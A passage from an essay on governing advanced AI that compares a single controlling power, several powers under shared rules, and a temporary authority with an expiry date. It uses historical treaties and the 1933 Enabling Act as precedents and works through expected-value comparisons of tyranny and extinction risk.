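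Several powers could instead follow shared rules without a common enforcer. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military activity on the continent and set territorial disputes aside. It has lasted more than sixty years, although seven of the original twelve members claimed land there. But control of Antarctica was never expected to determine who would dominate the world, as control of advanced AI might. Shared rules also weaken if members don't use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

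This arrangement keeps the most variety and leaves the most room for someone to refuse a tyrant's order, but it protects poorly against a technology that would cause disaster the first time anyone broke the rules on its use. If each of five powers independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying for a decade, the chance that all five comply is about 77 per cent. That may be good enough for a limit on advertising by AI, but not for a ban on a weapon that could kill everyone.

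A third compromise gives one authority broad powers for a fixed time, after which the members must negotiate again. MacAskill and Hadshar propose this for their coalition of democracies. It could let the world get through the most dangerous years without rushing to settle its permanent constitution.

An expiry date protects nobody if the people in power can extend it. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then parliament contained only his supporters, and it renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. A temporary AI authority would be safer if its powers lapsed unless every member renewed them, and if each member already held the chips and models it would need to operate independently afterwards. A promise to hand them over on the final day would protect members much less. But members that can leave easily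 may also leave too early, so these safeguards against tyranny would also make the authority weaker in an emergency.

### Facts and values

Some of the factual disagreements can be tested. Researchers can check whether models from different companies fail in the same ways. If they often do, a world of several AIs offers less protection than the 65 per cent figure suggests. Researchers could also learn whether AI helps people repair software or stop epidemics faster than it helps others attack. Having several powers looks safer the more AI favours defence.

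Whether alignment will succeed is harder to judge in advance. Someone who thinks it very unlikely has little reason to trust either a single AI or ten, and should want nobody to build such systems yet. If alignment will probably succeed, people can worry less about the AIs themselves and more about who commands them, which strengthens the case against a single ruler.

People who agreed on all these facts could still choose differently, depending on how bad they think lasting tyranny would be. Suppose a single power has a 60 per cent chance of producing an excellent world, worth 100, and a 40 per cent chance of producing a lasting tyranny. Suppose several powers have an 85 per cent chance of producing a quarrelsome but decent world, worth 70, and a 15 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone, worth 0. The expected value of several powers is then 59.5. If lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction,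 the expected value of one power is 60, so the two options are almost equal. If life under tyranny is still worth 20, the figure for one power rises to 68. If tyranny is worse than extinction, at −50, it falls to 40.

The value of 70 for the decent world is also a moral judgement. Someone who thinks most of what matters lies in a vast future that only a well-run world could reach might give it 10, and would then accept large risks for a chance at the excellent world. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might give it 95, because peace, health and freedom are most of what those people could want.

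Self-government may also matter apart from its results. If a kind and competent ruler gave everyone a comfortable life, many people would still object to having no say in how they were governed.
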